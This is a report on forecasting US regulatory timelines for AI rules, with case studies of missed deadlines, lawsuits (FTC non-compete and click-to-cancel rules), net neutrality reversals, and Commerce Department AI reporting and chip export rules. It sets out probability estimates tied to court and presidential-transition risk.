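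The final rule appeared in the *Federal Register* on April 7, 2014, nine months before the latest target date and before any court order. The lawsuit probably hurried the department, which could move this fast only because it had already written a full draft in 2011. The rule gave manufacturers until May 1, 2018 to put cameras in every new light vehicle, according to the trade magazine School Transportation News. Many recent models already offered them as an option.

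The rule applied in full ten years and two months after the Act was signed. The proposal took two years and nine months, the final rule another three years and four months, and the phase-in just over four years.

A forecaster in 2008 who added the average overrun for significant rules, 508 days, to the deadline would have predicted a final rule in July 2012. That was 21 months too early, compared with 37 months for the deadline itself. The base rate would have improved the forecast but not produced a good single date. The deadline was still plausible, since the four transportation rules in GAO's sample took just over three years on average, about as long as Congress allowed.

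The base rates were more useful for predicting that the Transportation Department would miss its deadline than for predicting by how much. It met only 29% of the statutory deadlines that fell between 2009 and 2012. Measured from the proposal, however, the camera rule took longer than at least 90% of the Interior Department's rules, so a forecast range would have had to include the slowest tenth of those rules to cover it.

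### The drone identification rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio. In July 2016 Congress told the agency to report on technical standards for identifying drones remotely within a year, and to issue rules or guidance within a year of the report, which implied a deadline of about July 2018.

The FAA published its proposal on December 31, 2019, and the final rule on January 15, 2021. Nearly all the delay came before the proposal. Going from proposal to final rule took just over a year, which is ordinary compared with the Interior Department's past rules.

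The FAA's rule required manufacturers to comply by September 16, 2022 and pilots by September 16, 2023. Shortly before each date, the agency announced that it would generally not enforce the rule until December 16, 2022 for manufacturers and March 16, 2024 for pilots. Pilots were having trouble buying the add-on broadcast devices that older drones needed, and the FAA had not yet approved enough of the sites where drones could fly without them. The EU later had a similar problem with its AI Act, when technical standards arrived late.

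The FAA kept the application date, so pilots' legal duty still began in September 2023, but it delayed by six months the date when penalties became possible. A company that reads only the rule would miss such a change, because agencies can announce it in a short policy notice.

The table compares official and actual dates for the two rules. Neither had an official date for its first penalty.

| Milestone | Official date | Where the date came from | Actual date | Difference |
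|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras: final rule | February 2011 | 2008 Act | April 7, 2014 | 37 months late |
| Cameras: final rule | December 31, 2011 | First postponement | April 7, 2014 | 27 months late |
| Cameras: final rule | February 29, 2012 | Second postponement | April 7, 2014 | 25 months late |
| Cameras: final rule | December 31, 2012 | Third postponement | April 7, 2014 | 15 months late |
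| Cameras: final rule | January 2, 2015 | Fourth postponement | April 7, 2014 | 9 months early |
| Cameras: all new light vehicles | 2014 | 2010 proposal | May 1, 2018 | About 4 years late |
| Cameras: all new light vehicles | May 1, 2018 | 2014 final rule | May 1, 2018 | On time |
| Drones: rule or guidance | About July 2018 | 2016 Act | January 15, 2021 | 30 months late |
| Drones: enforcement against manufacturers | September 16, 2022 | 2021 final rule | December 16, 2022 | 3 months late |
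| Drones: enforcement against pilots | September 16, 2023 | 2021 final rule | March 16, 2024 | 6 months late |

Dates set by Congress were off by two and a half years or more, while dates in the final rules were off by six months at most. This is probably because, once a rule is final, the agency has finished writing it and mainly the companies' preparations remain. Two rules are too few to prove the pattern, and a new government or a court can still change a date in a final rule.

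### Suits to compel a late rule

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies work, requires them to act "within a reasonable time". People harmed by a delay can ask a court to compel an agency to act, but *Agency Delay* describes three obstacles they face.

A court can compel an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action. If the statute says that an agency "may" write a rule, a lawsuit to force it to do so usually fails. In *Anglers Conservation Network v. Pritzker*, an appeals court rejected a claim that the federal fisheries agency had to protect two kinds of fish, because the law only permitted it to step in. In another case, the court could not order the Interior Department to finish a review of its environmental procedures that it had started after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, even though it had done nothing more for over six years. A lawsuit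 to force an agency to finish an AI rule that it started on its own initiative would usually fail for the same reason.

Next, the delay must be unreasonable. Without a statutory deadline, most courts weigh the length of the delay, the harm it causes, the agency's other priorities and any bad faith, and they usually defer to the agency. A missed statutory deadline makes the challenge much stronger. Some courts then always order the agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several.

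Even if a suit succeeds, the court can only order the agency to act promptly or by a certain date. It can't tell the agency what the rule should say, so the agency could meet the date with a weaker rule than the plaintiffs wanted.

Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80% of the deadlines set by courts, compared with 47% of those set by Congress. But courts set fewer than 600 deadlines in 20 years, and more than 500 of them applied to the EPA and the Interior Department, mostly in cases about air quality and endangered species. The gap may partly reflect those agencies' long experience with such cases. Courts also often set deadlines late in the rulemaking process, when the agency may have already done much of the work.

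The rule on hexavalent chromium, a hazardous compound common in dyes and anti-corrosion coatings, shows that an agency can delay for years before a court orders it to act. A union and Public Citizen petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for protection in July 1993. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. Public Citizen sued again in 2002 with another union, and this time the court ordered the agency to proceed. The two sides then agreed on a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006, and the agency met both dates. The timetable was reliable, but it came nine years after the petition and gave the agency more than three more years to finish the rule.

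A forecaster should therefore treat a court-ordered date as a strong prediction, but should not count on a court setting one. In the camera case, the suit came two and a half years after the deadline. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes another case in which a court set new dates for the EPA six years after the agency missed a statutory deadline.

Congress can make a deadline firmer by attaching a penalty for missing it, which lawyers call a "hammer". Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, the proposed rules on food labels would become binding automatically if the final rules were not ready within 24 months. A 1984 law included a ban on certain methods of waste disposal that would take effect if the EPA did not regulate them in time. The Congressional Research Service considers hammers fairly effective, but reports that they can lead agencies to rush rules and neglect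 other work. Wu instead proposes rewarding agencies that finish a rule on time by having courts review it less strictly.

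## Lawsuits: the non-compete and click-to-cancel rules

Lawsuits can delay a finished rule's requirements or end them altogether. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, published a ban on most non-compete clauses and a rule to make subscriptions easy to cancel. Courts struck down both shortly before their main requirements were due to take effect.

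### How a suit changes the timetable

Companies and trade associations bring many of these suits. So do state attorneys general from the party that doesn't hold the presidency, as *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes. Groups that want stricter rules also sue. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) cites a review of appeals court cases about agencies' economic analysis. In 56% of the rulings that struck down part of an agency's decision, the court suggested that the agency had regulated too little.

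Some statutes require challengers to file directly in a federal appeals court within 60 days of publication. Other suits start before one district court judge, and the loser can appeal, which adds a stage. Plaintiffs can often choose the court, and their preferences have changed. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto found in *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts* that over half of the challenges to President Clinton's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that has traditionally handled such cases. Almost 40% of the challenges to President Biden's began in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, or in one of its district courts. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that often sues regulators, also shifted its suits from Washington to Texas and won more often there, according to Weinberger, Will and Gleason (2024) in *Chamber of Commerce's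 Wins Offer Playbook on Rule Challenges*.

Companies must still meet a rule's application date after someone sues to block it, unless a court grants a stay or the agency postpones the date. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court refused to stay four EPA rules on power plants and on oil and gas installations. But the FTC postponed a rule on car dealers' sales practices seven weeks after publishing it, because dealers had sued, and the rule never took effect.

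Judges who find a rule unlawful can cancel it ("vacate" it), strike down only part of it, or send it back to the agency without cancelling it ("remand without vacatur"). In the last case, the duties stay in force while the agency fixes the flaw.

Revesz, who headed the White House's regulatory review office (OIRA) until January 2025, puts the median time from filing to decision in the D.C. Circuit at about a year. Challengers have 60 days to file, so a typical decision comes about 14 months after a rule is published. The Supreme Court may then hear the case. If an agency finishes a rule in a president's last year, the D.C. Circuit therefore often decides the case under the next president, whose lawyers may ask the court to pause it.

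### What the Supreme Court changed

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended 40 years of *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a sweeping new power under an old statute. Both decisions matter for AI because, without a new AI law, an agency would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other things.

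The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors strong regulation, reviewed 91 decisions made after *Loper Bright* and found that agencies won about 57% of the time, down from roughly 70% before. Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports these figures in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). The foundation welcomes the fall as a correction and the think tank regrets it, but neither disputes the figures. With only 91 decisions, the 57% has a margin of error of about ten points. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 court cases, also cautions that the effect of deference is hard to infer from win rates.

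In *Corner Post* (2024), the Court also held that the six-year period for filing most suits under the Administrative Procedure Act starts when the rule first harms the plaintiff, not when the agency publishes it. A company founded next year could therefore challenge a rule from 2010. The decision doesn't extend the 60-day limits in other statutes.

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Court held that judges probably can't issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. It left open whether they can still vacate a rule for everyone, and an appeals court vacated the click-to-cancel rule less than two weeks later. The main threat to a new rule, that a court will vacate it, therefore remains.

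*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) affects the first penalty under a rule. The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must seek penalties for securities fraud in federal court rather than before its own in-house judge. Other agencies that use in-house judges may face the same objection.

### How often rules end up in court

Dimenstein and colleagues found that opponents challenged only 397 (21%) of the 1,870 major rules that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration in court. The share rose from just under 17% for Clinton's rules to just over 28% for Trump's.

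Of the 320 challenged rules on which a court issued an opinion, 49% survived in full. The share was 63% for Clinton's rules and 31% for Trump's. Biden's did better than Trump's but worse than those of earlier presidents. Older studies put agencies' win rates between 64% and 81%, according to Bloomberg Law. Those rates are likely higher partly because the studies covered many kinds of agency decision, while Dimenstein and colleagues looked only at the largest rules. Judges appointed by Republican presidents upheld major rules as often as those appointed by Democratic presidents.

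If 51% of 320 rules lost at least partly in court, they make up about 9% of all major rules. But major rules include many that set payments under federal programs such as Medicare, which rarely give the companies an AI rule would regulate a reason to sue. Carrigan and colleagues excluded spending and tax rules, leaving 126 economically significant rules that required or prohibited conduct. Courts overturned at least part of 23 of them, or 18%. An AI rule that imposes duties on companies belongs in this second group.

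The likelihood of a lawsuit also varies by agency. Opponents challenged 76% of the EPA's major rules but only 18% of those from the Department of Health and Human Services. Only 36% of the EPA's challenged rules survived in full, or 62% if mixed results count as wins for the agency, including those where the court left the rule in force.

The EPA's challenge rate was already high in the early 2000s. Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise?*, found that opponents challenged 75% of the economically significant rules the agency issued between 2001 and 2005. Those rules generally took one and a half to two years to finalize, and the strictest procedures added little time. Johnson cautioned that the EPA might have looked fast because it was avoiding its most contentious rules. Revesz reports shorter times for newer rules. The median time from proposal to final rule was 366 days for EPA rules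 that cleared White House review in April 2016, 356 days for those that cleared in April 2020, and 315 days for those that cleared in April 2024.

Rates for less important rules are much lower. Scholars in the 1980s and 1990s often repeated the claim that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese and Walters's *Litigating EPA Rules* (2020) traced that claim to a guess by a former head of the agency and found a "fairly modest rate" of review over 50 years. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution.

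The likelihood of a lawsuit also depends on the industry. Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched court records for every major federal health and safety regulator and found that some large industries routinely sue their regulator, while others have rarely done so for 25 years or more. AI companies have little history with their own federal regulator, so a forecaster has to guess which pattern they will follow. One of Carrigan's co-authors interviewed officials, who said that the likelihood of a suit depends mostly on how costly and controversial the rule is.

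### The non-compete rule

A non-compete clause bars workers from joining or starting a competing business for some time after they leave a job. In January 2023, the FTC proposed banning nearly all such clauses, and it published the final rule on May 7, 2024. Companies had until September 4 to comply.

Employers and trade groups challenged the non-compete rule in three district courts, according to the FTC's notice *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). On July 23, 2024, a judge in Pennsylvania refused to block the rule. On August 15 a judge in Florida blocked it, but only for the company that had sued. On August 20, 15 days before the rule was due to apply, a judge in Texas set it aside nationwide in a case brought by the tax firm Ryan. The Texas judge held that Congress hadn't given the FTC the power to issue the rule and that the agency had justified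 it poorly.

One loss was enough to cancel a rule, so the number of suits matters. If three courts each had an independent 30% chance of cancelling a rule, the chance that at least one would do so would be 66%. In practice the suits raise similar arguments, so the true figure is between 30% and 66%. Among major rules challenged in court, 10% of those from George W. Bush's administration and 33% of those from Trump's first faced suits in more than one federal court.

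The FTC appealed in October 2024, under Biden. The new administration asked the appeals court for a 120-day pause in March 2025 and for more time in July, as WBHM reports in *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes*. On September 5, 2025, the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the appeal. The new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the rule as a commissioner. In a statement that day, he objected that the rule would have voided 30 million existing contracts.

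### The click-to-cancel rule

Many subscriptions renew and charge the customer until the customer cancels, an arrangement lawyers call a "negative option". An FTC rule from 1973 covers only plans in which a seller regularly ships goods, such as a book of the month, unless the customer declines them. The FTC published an advance notice on updating this rule in October 2019, a proposal in April 2023 and the final rule on November 15, 2024. Among other things, the final rule required sellers to offer a simple way to cancel.

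Businesses challenged the click-to-cancel rule in four appeals courts, and a judicial panel sent all the cases to the Eighth Circuit. The FTC postponed the compliance deadline for the rule's main requirements from May 14 to July 14, 2025. On July 8, the court vacated the whole rule because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of its costs and benefits. The agency had initially estimated that the rule's economic effect would be too small to require one.

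| Milestone | Non-compete rule | Click-to-cancel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | None | October 2019 |
| Proposed rule | January 2023 | April 2023 |
| Final rule published | May 7, 2024 | November 15, 2024 |
| Main duties due to apply | September 4, 2024 | July 14, 2025 |
| Court cancels the rule | August 20, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| FTC removes the text | February 12, 2026 | February 12, 2026 |

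The final non-compete and click-to-cancel rules came about 16 and 19 months after they were proposed, which is ordinary for contested rules. A forecaster using the Interior Department's record would have predicted that timing well but not the outcome of the lawsuits.

The Fifth Circuit also vacated the car dealer rule on procedural grounds in January 2025, nearly 13 months after publication, because the FTC hadn't issued an advance notice. Skipping these steps probably saved the agency some months, but courts vacated two rules as a result. Carrigan and colleagues similarly found that rules with better economic analysis were less likely to be overturned in court, provided that the agency had explained how it used the analysis. Forecasts may therefore need to give unusually quick rules a higher chance of vacatur.

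After a procedural defeat, the agency can try again, but it has to start near the beginning. The FTC issued a new advance notice on March 11, 2026, with comments due by April 13. The notice contains no draft text, and in it the FTC asks whether a new rule is needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). The first attempt took just over five years from advance notice to final rule, and the same pace would put a second final rule in spring 2031. Public Citizen's average of 4.4 years for large rules with an advance notice would put it in summer 2030. There is also a good chance that the FTC never issues a second final rule.

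Companies can still face similar duties under other laws. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Those claims were based partly on a 2010 statute. New York City announced its own click-to-cancel rule in July 2026, effective October 1 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

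### From a delay to a chance of never

Suppose an agency has just published a final AI rule with a fixed application date. This example assumes a 75% chance that someone sues, the same as for the EPA's most important rules. If someone sues, there is an assumed 40% chance that a court cancels the rule, a 20% chance that the rule survives but applies a year late, and a 40% chance that it survives and applies on schedule. The 40% chance of cancellation is a guess, a little below the share of challenged major rules that lose at least in part.

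| What happens | Chance | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | 25% | On time |
| Rule survives a suit on schedule | 75% × 40% = 30% | On time |
| Rule survives a suit after a pause | 75% × 20% = 15% | One year late |
| Court cancels the rule | 75% × 40% = 30% | Never |

The chance that the duties apply is 55% on the official date and 70% a year later. When they do apply, the average delay is under three months (15/70 of a year). A forecast that gave only this delay would make the rule look nearly certain, even though there is a 30% chance that the duties never apply.

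No date gives this rule an 80% chance of applying, because it could be cancelled after a suit. For the Edinburgh tram, by contrast, Arup could name a budget that the project had an 80% chance of staying within. If the chance of cancellation after a suit were above two-thirds, no date would give the rule even a 50% chance. A rule that is still a proposal could also be abandoned, which lowers its maximum chance of ever applying to about 62%, assuming proposals are completed at the Interior Department's rate of 88%.

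The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Using the 18% that Carrigan and colleagues found instead of 30% would raise the ceiling for a final rule to 82%. A court may also cancel only part of a rule, and an agency may replace a cancelled rule years later.

### Rules that survive and firms that prepare early

About nine in ten major rules went without even a partial loss in court. The FTC's non-compete and click-to-cancel cases are memorable because the agency lost, so estimating from them would overstate how often agencies lose.

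Companies also often have to act before a court does. Revesz argues that when judges refuse a stay, companies are more likely to make lasting investments to comply, because the deadline still applies. Courts struck down both FTC rules shortly before companies had to comply: the Texas ruling came 15 days before the non-compete ban was due to apply, and the Eighth Circuit's ruling came six days before the deadline for subscription sellers. A seller that needed months to rebuild its cancellation page would have had to start long before the ruling. There seems to be no count of how many did. Even if a company thinks a rule will probably be struck down, it should decide when to start work based on the application date and the time it needs.

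## Changes of president: net neutrality and the AI chip export rule

A new president can stop or undo many of the previous administration's rules, most easily those that agencies have not finished by Inauguration Day, January 20. This happened to two federal AI rules from the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The Commerce Department never finished one and never enforced the other.

### What a new administration can do

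On a new president's first day, the White House usually freezes rulemaking with a memo telling agencies to stop work on unfinished rules and pull back any that the *Federal Register* has not yet published. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, found that all four administrations it studied imposed a moratorium and withdrew some of their predecessors' unfinished rules. In the 2001 memo, the White House exempted rules with statutory or court deadlines, and it asked independent agencies to comply but did not require it.

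An agency can usually withdraw a proposed rule for any reason, without inviting comments. Withdrawing a final rule that is awaiting publication is harder than it used to be. The government opens such documents to public inspection shortly before publishing them, and in a 2022 decision excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the D.C. Circuit held that once a rule is open for inspection, the agency must go through notice and comment to repeal it. Febrizio's *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* counts 42 documents that the Trump administration withdrew at this stage in January 2017 and 18 that the Biden administration withdrew in 2021. Most were notices, not rules.

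According to Revesz, new administrations routinely postpone by 60 days rules that their predecessors published but that have not yet taken effect. The usual wait between publication and effect is 30 days, or 60 for major rules, though an agency can skip it for "good cause". Courts let an agency postpone a rule before its effective date, but the agency needs a new round of comments to suspend a rule already in effect.

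Congress can also repeal recent rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Repeal requires a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, and a Senate minority can't block it by filibuster. If an agency finishes a rule in the last 60 working days of a congressional session, the next Congress gets a new chance to repeal it. After a repeal, the agency can't issue "substantially the same" rule again unless Congress passes a new law. Before 2017, Congress had used the act only once, to repeal a rule on workplace injuries in 2001. *Regulation in Transition* (Davis Noll and Revesz, 2019) reports that Congress repealed 14 rules this way early in President Trump's first term.

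If opponents have already sued over a rule, the new administration can ask the court to pause the case (hold it "in abeyance") while the agency reconsiders the rule. During the pause, the court can't issue a ruling that upholds the rule and so makes it harder to repeal. In early 2025 the D.C. Circuit paused the cases on Biden's greenhouse gas limits for power plants and on his standards for fine-particle pollution.

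Rules already in force are the hardest to remove. The agency has to propose and finish a repeal, explain the change and defend the repeal in court. If companies have already bought equipment to comply, a repeal saves them less money and is harder to justify. A few statutes forbid weakening a rule at all. The Energy Department, for example, can't replace an appliance efficiency standard with a looser one.

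An administration can also announce that it will not enforce a rule. This requires no comment period, but the rule remains law, so companies have to guess whether it will be enforced later.

### Completions and withdrawals around transitions

Agencies hurry to finish rules before a president leaves. GAO reported in 2018 that agencies under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama published about 2.5 times as many economically significant rules in the four months before a handover as in the same months of other years.

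*Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008) found a smaller increase among rules of all sizes. It used the Unified Agenda for 1983 to 2003 to estimate the effect of a president's final year on ten agencies, controlling for which party held the White House and Congress. The result implies that the agencies finished about 42% more rules between November 1 and January 19 of that year than in the same weeks of other years.

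Rules finished during a presidential transition are rarely new projects. Public Citizen's *'Midnight Rules' Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* (2016) covers economically significant rules from 1999 to 2015. Those finished in transition periods took an average of 3.6 years, compared with 2.8 years for the others. They also spent longer in White House review, 130 days compared with 115. The washing machine standard of January 2001 had been in development for more than six years. Public Citizen favors regulation and published the figures to rebut the charge that such rules are rushed. The figures suggest that agencies use the last months of a presidency to finish old projects, so a rule that has been pending for years has an unusually good chance of being finished just before a handover and a poor chance just after it.

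The evidence on withdrawals is weaker. In O'Connell's data, cabinet departments withdrew the most rules in 1995, 2001 and 2002. The 2001 and 2002 peaks followed a change of party in the White House, but the 1995 peak came just after the Republicans took control of Congress, while Clinton was still president. O'Connell's estimate implies that withdrawals roughly doubled after a change of party in Congress, although the margin of error runs from almost no increase to nearly four times as many. O'Connell found no significant effect from a new party in the White House, but the data covered only two such changes, in 1993 and 2001, which is too few to show that the effect is small. Earlier work by Gersen and O'Connell found that rules take longer to finish when control of the White House or Congress changes after they are proposed.

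The data also predate the aggressive reversals that began in 2017. Revesz now considers it "exceedingly unlikely" that an administration would complete rules begun by a predecessor from the other party.

The Biden administration planned for this. Its White House review office, which Revesz led, finished reviewing 81 significant final rules in April 2024 and only four in May. The office completed 52% of its final-year reviews by the end of April, compared with 17% to 22% under the three previous administrations that lost the White House. The Unified Agenda had listed later completion dates for five of the ten EPA rules in the April group. Agencies rarely beat their target dates, but an approaching election can lead them to finish early.

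All 81 rules had reached Congress by August 2, 2024, two weeks before the cutoff after which the next Congress could repeal newly submitted rules. Nobody could know the cutoff in advance, because it depends on how many days Congress meets. On August 21, the Congressional Research Service still estimated it as August 1.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or charging for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, 2015 and 2024. At most three of its five commissioners can belong to the same party, so its majority usually changes with the presidency, though not always quickly.

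The FCC proposed the first net neutrality rules in October 2009 and adopted them on December 21, 2010. They took effect on November 20, 2011, after a White House review of their paperwork requirements. Verizon sued, and on January 14, 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination but upheld a duty to disclose network practices. The court held that the FCC couldn't regulate internet providers as "common carriers", companies such as telephone networks that must serve everyone on equal terms, because it had chosen not to classify them that way.

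The FCC tried again in May 2014, and in February 2015 it adopted rules that did classify providers as common carriers. The rules took effect on June 12, 2015, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them a year later.

Trump took office in January 2017. Within two weeks the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, closed an inquiry into "zero-rating", the practice of exempting some services from customers' data limits. The FCC proposed repealing the net neutrality rules in May, adopted the repeal in December, and ended the duties on June 11, 2018, almost 17 months after the inauguration. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but the House never voted on it.

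When Biden took office in 2021, the FCC had two Democrats and two Republicans. The Senate did not confirm a fifth commissioner until September 2023, 32 months into his 48-month term. The FCC proposed to restore the net neutrality rules the next month and adopted them on April 25, 2024. That was early enough to avoid repeal by the next Congress but left too little time to finish the lawsuits. The Sixth Circuit, an appeals court in Ohio, blocked the rules ten days before they were due to take effect on July 22 and struck them down on January 2, 2025.

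| Rules | Proposed | Adopted | Duties in force | Months in force | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | October 2009 | December 2010 | November 20, 2011 to January 14, 2014 | 26 | Court |
| 2015 | May 2014 | February 2015 | June 12, 2015 to June 11, 2018 | 36 | New FCC majority |
| 2024 | October 2023 | April 2024 | Never | 0 | Court |

The main duties therefore bound providers for 62 of the 182 months between the first proposal and the final defeat, or about a third. For almost 17 of those months, the FCC's chairman wanted to end the duties.

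The FCC took six to 14 months from proposal to adoption, compared with an average of almost two years for its rules in O'Connell's data, so slow rulemaking was not the cause. A forecaster using that average would have expected adoption to take longer than it did, and would have been far too optimistic about what followed. The FCC seems never to have fined a company for blocking or slowing traffic under any of the three sets of rules. In June 2015 it proposed fining AT&T $100 million, but for allegedly violating the disclosure requirement.

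The 2025 ruling probably also stops the rules from changing each time the other party takes control of the FCC. While courts deferred to agencies, the D.C. Circuit could accept the common-carrier classification in 2016 and its reversal in 2019. After *Loper Bright*, the Sixth Circuit decided for itself that the statute does not treat internet providers as common carriers. A future FCC majority can't adopt the same rules again unless the Supreme Court disagrees or Congress changes the law. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and it survived an appeal in January 2022.

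### The reporting rule for large AI models

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government prepare industry for national defense. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024), describes the proposed rule that followed.

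The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published the proposal on September 11, 2024. Developers would have had to report every quarter on any model that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, including their plans for the next six months. Owners of computing clusters linked by very fast connections and able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second would also have had to report, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

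BIS proposed the reporting rule 131 days before Biden left office. That was about half the 244 days that the Commerce Department, the fastest of the ten agencies in O'Connell's data, took on average to complete a rule after proposing it. At the average pace the rule would have been final in mid-May 2025, and a contested rule on a new subject would probably have taken longer.

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that had directed BIS to write its proposed reporting rule. BIS never published a final rule, although the Defense Production Act still allowed one. No other binding federal reporting duty for large models seems to have replaced it.

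### The AI chip export rule

BIS published the second rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (AI Diffusion Rule), on January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration. It would have required a license to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, with terms that varied by country. It also contained the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training.

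The AI chip export rule was an interim final rule that took effect at once, so its effective date could not simply be postponed. But companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, write a replacement and not enforce the old text in the meantime, so companies never had to comply with its main requirements.

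The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to other agencies in late February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that it too would have required US approval for exports to any country. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from White House review about two weeks later, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

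BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, in another interim final rule on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already provide such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

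The new rule also restores older license requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned customers. It keeps parts of the Biden rule, including one license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide controls on foreign-made chips that rely on US technology.

The AI Diffusion Rule formally remained in the regulations for those 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about the parts that wrote earlier BIS guidance into law.

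### Counting back from the next inauguration

A forecaster can account for a change of president by comparing a rule's expected dates with the next inauguration, on January 20, 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from another elected term, so a new president is almost certain, though the party in power may not change. A rule gains some protection if it reaches certain stages before the inauguration.

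| Protection | Latest date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals court decides before the handover | Final rule published by about November 20, 2027 | Median of 14 months from publication to a D.C. Circuit decision |
| Next Congress can't use fast-track repeal | Final rule published and sent to Congress by about early August 2028 | Cutoff of August 16 in 2024 |
| Major rule takes effect before the handover | Final rule published by November 21, 2028 | 60-day wait |
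| Other rule takes effect before the handover | Final rule published by December 21, 2028 | 30-day wait |

The first date is already close for rules that agencies have not yet proposed. At the pace of the EPA rules that Revesz timed, a rule proposed in early December 2026 would become final between mid-October and early December 2027, and a typical court decision would come between December 2028 and February 2029.

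Rules that an agency starts from scratch today are more exposed to a change of president. Revesz estimates that agencies usually take two years or more to propose a rule and at least another year to make it final, so a rule started now would be final in December 2029 at the earliest, after the next president takes office. Davis Noll and Revesz conclude that a president now needs two terms to make major rules last.

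For a proposed rule, the extra chance of abandonment is roughly:

chance that it is unfinished on Inauguration Day × chance that the other party wins × chance that the new administration drops it

Suppose the other party has a 50% chance of winning the presidency and would drop an unfinished AI rule 80% of the time. If the rule moves like the Interior Department's endangered species rules, it has about a 60% chance of completion within a year of its proposal and 85% within two. A rule proposed in January 2027 would then have a 6% chance of being abandoned because of a change of president (15% × 50% × 80%), on top of the ordinary risk that the agency never finishes it. The added chance is 16% for a rule proposed in January 2028. For one proposed in early July 2028, 200 days before the handover, it is at least 24%, because even among all Interior rules only about 40% were complete within 200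 days of proposal.

The 80% is a judgment, and forecasters should adjust it for each rule. It should be lower if the rule has a statutory deadline, since agencies seldom withdraw such rules, or if both parties support the policy. Trump's officials dropped the AI Diffusion Rule but kept restricting China's access to advanced chips, and George W. Bush's administration kept Clinton's washing machine standard. For a rule that depends only on an executive order, as the reporting proposal largely did, 80% may be too low. Agencies also finish rules faster as an election approaches, so somewhat fewer rules will be unfinished than past averages imply.

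The same comparison applies to the application date. BIS finished the chip rule before the inauguration, but companies did not have to comply until 115 days afterwards, so the new administration had time to cancel it without disrupting anyone's business. The first penalty usually comes after the application date. Even if a federal AI rule becomes final in 2027 and survives in court, the next administration will probably decide whether to issue the first fine.

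## Rules made in months: chip controls and China's generative AI measures

Some binding rules take effect within months of the first draft. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China without first publishing a proposal. In 2023 China's rules on generative AI became binding 126 days after regulators published a draft. Both were much faster than important US rules usually are, so a forecaster needs to know when an AI rule is likely to move this quickly.

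### Skipping the proposal

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency can skip the proposal and the comment period if it has "good cause", meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies tend to cite "impracticable" when a legal deadline is close and "contrary to the public interest" in emergencies. They cite "unnecessary" when comments could hardly change the result, for example because Congress has already dictated the rule's content. The act also exempts some categories of rule from both steps, including those that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Other statutes add more exemptions.

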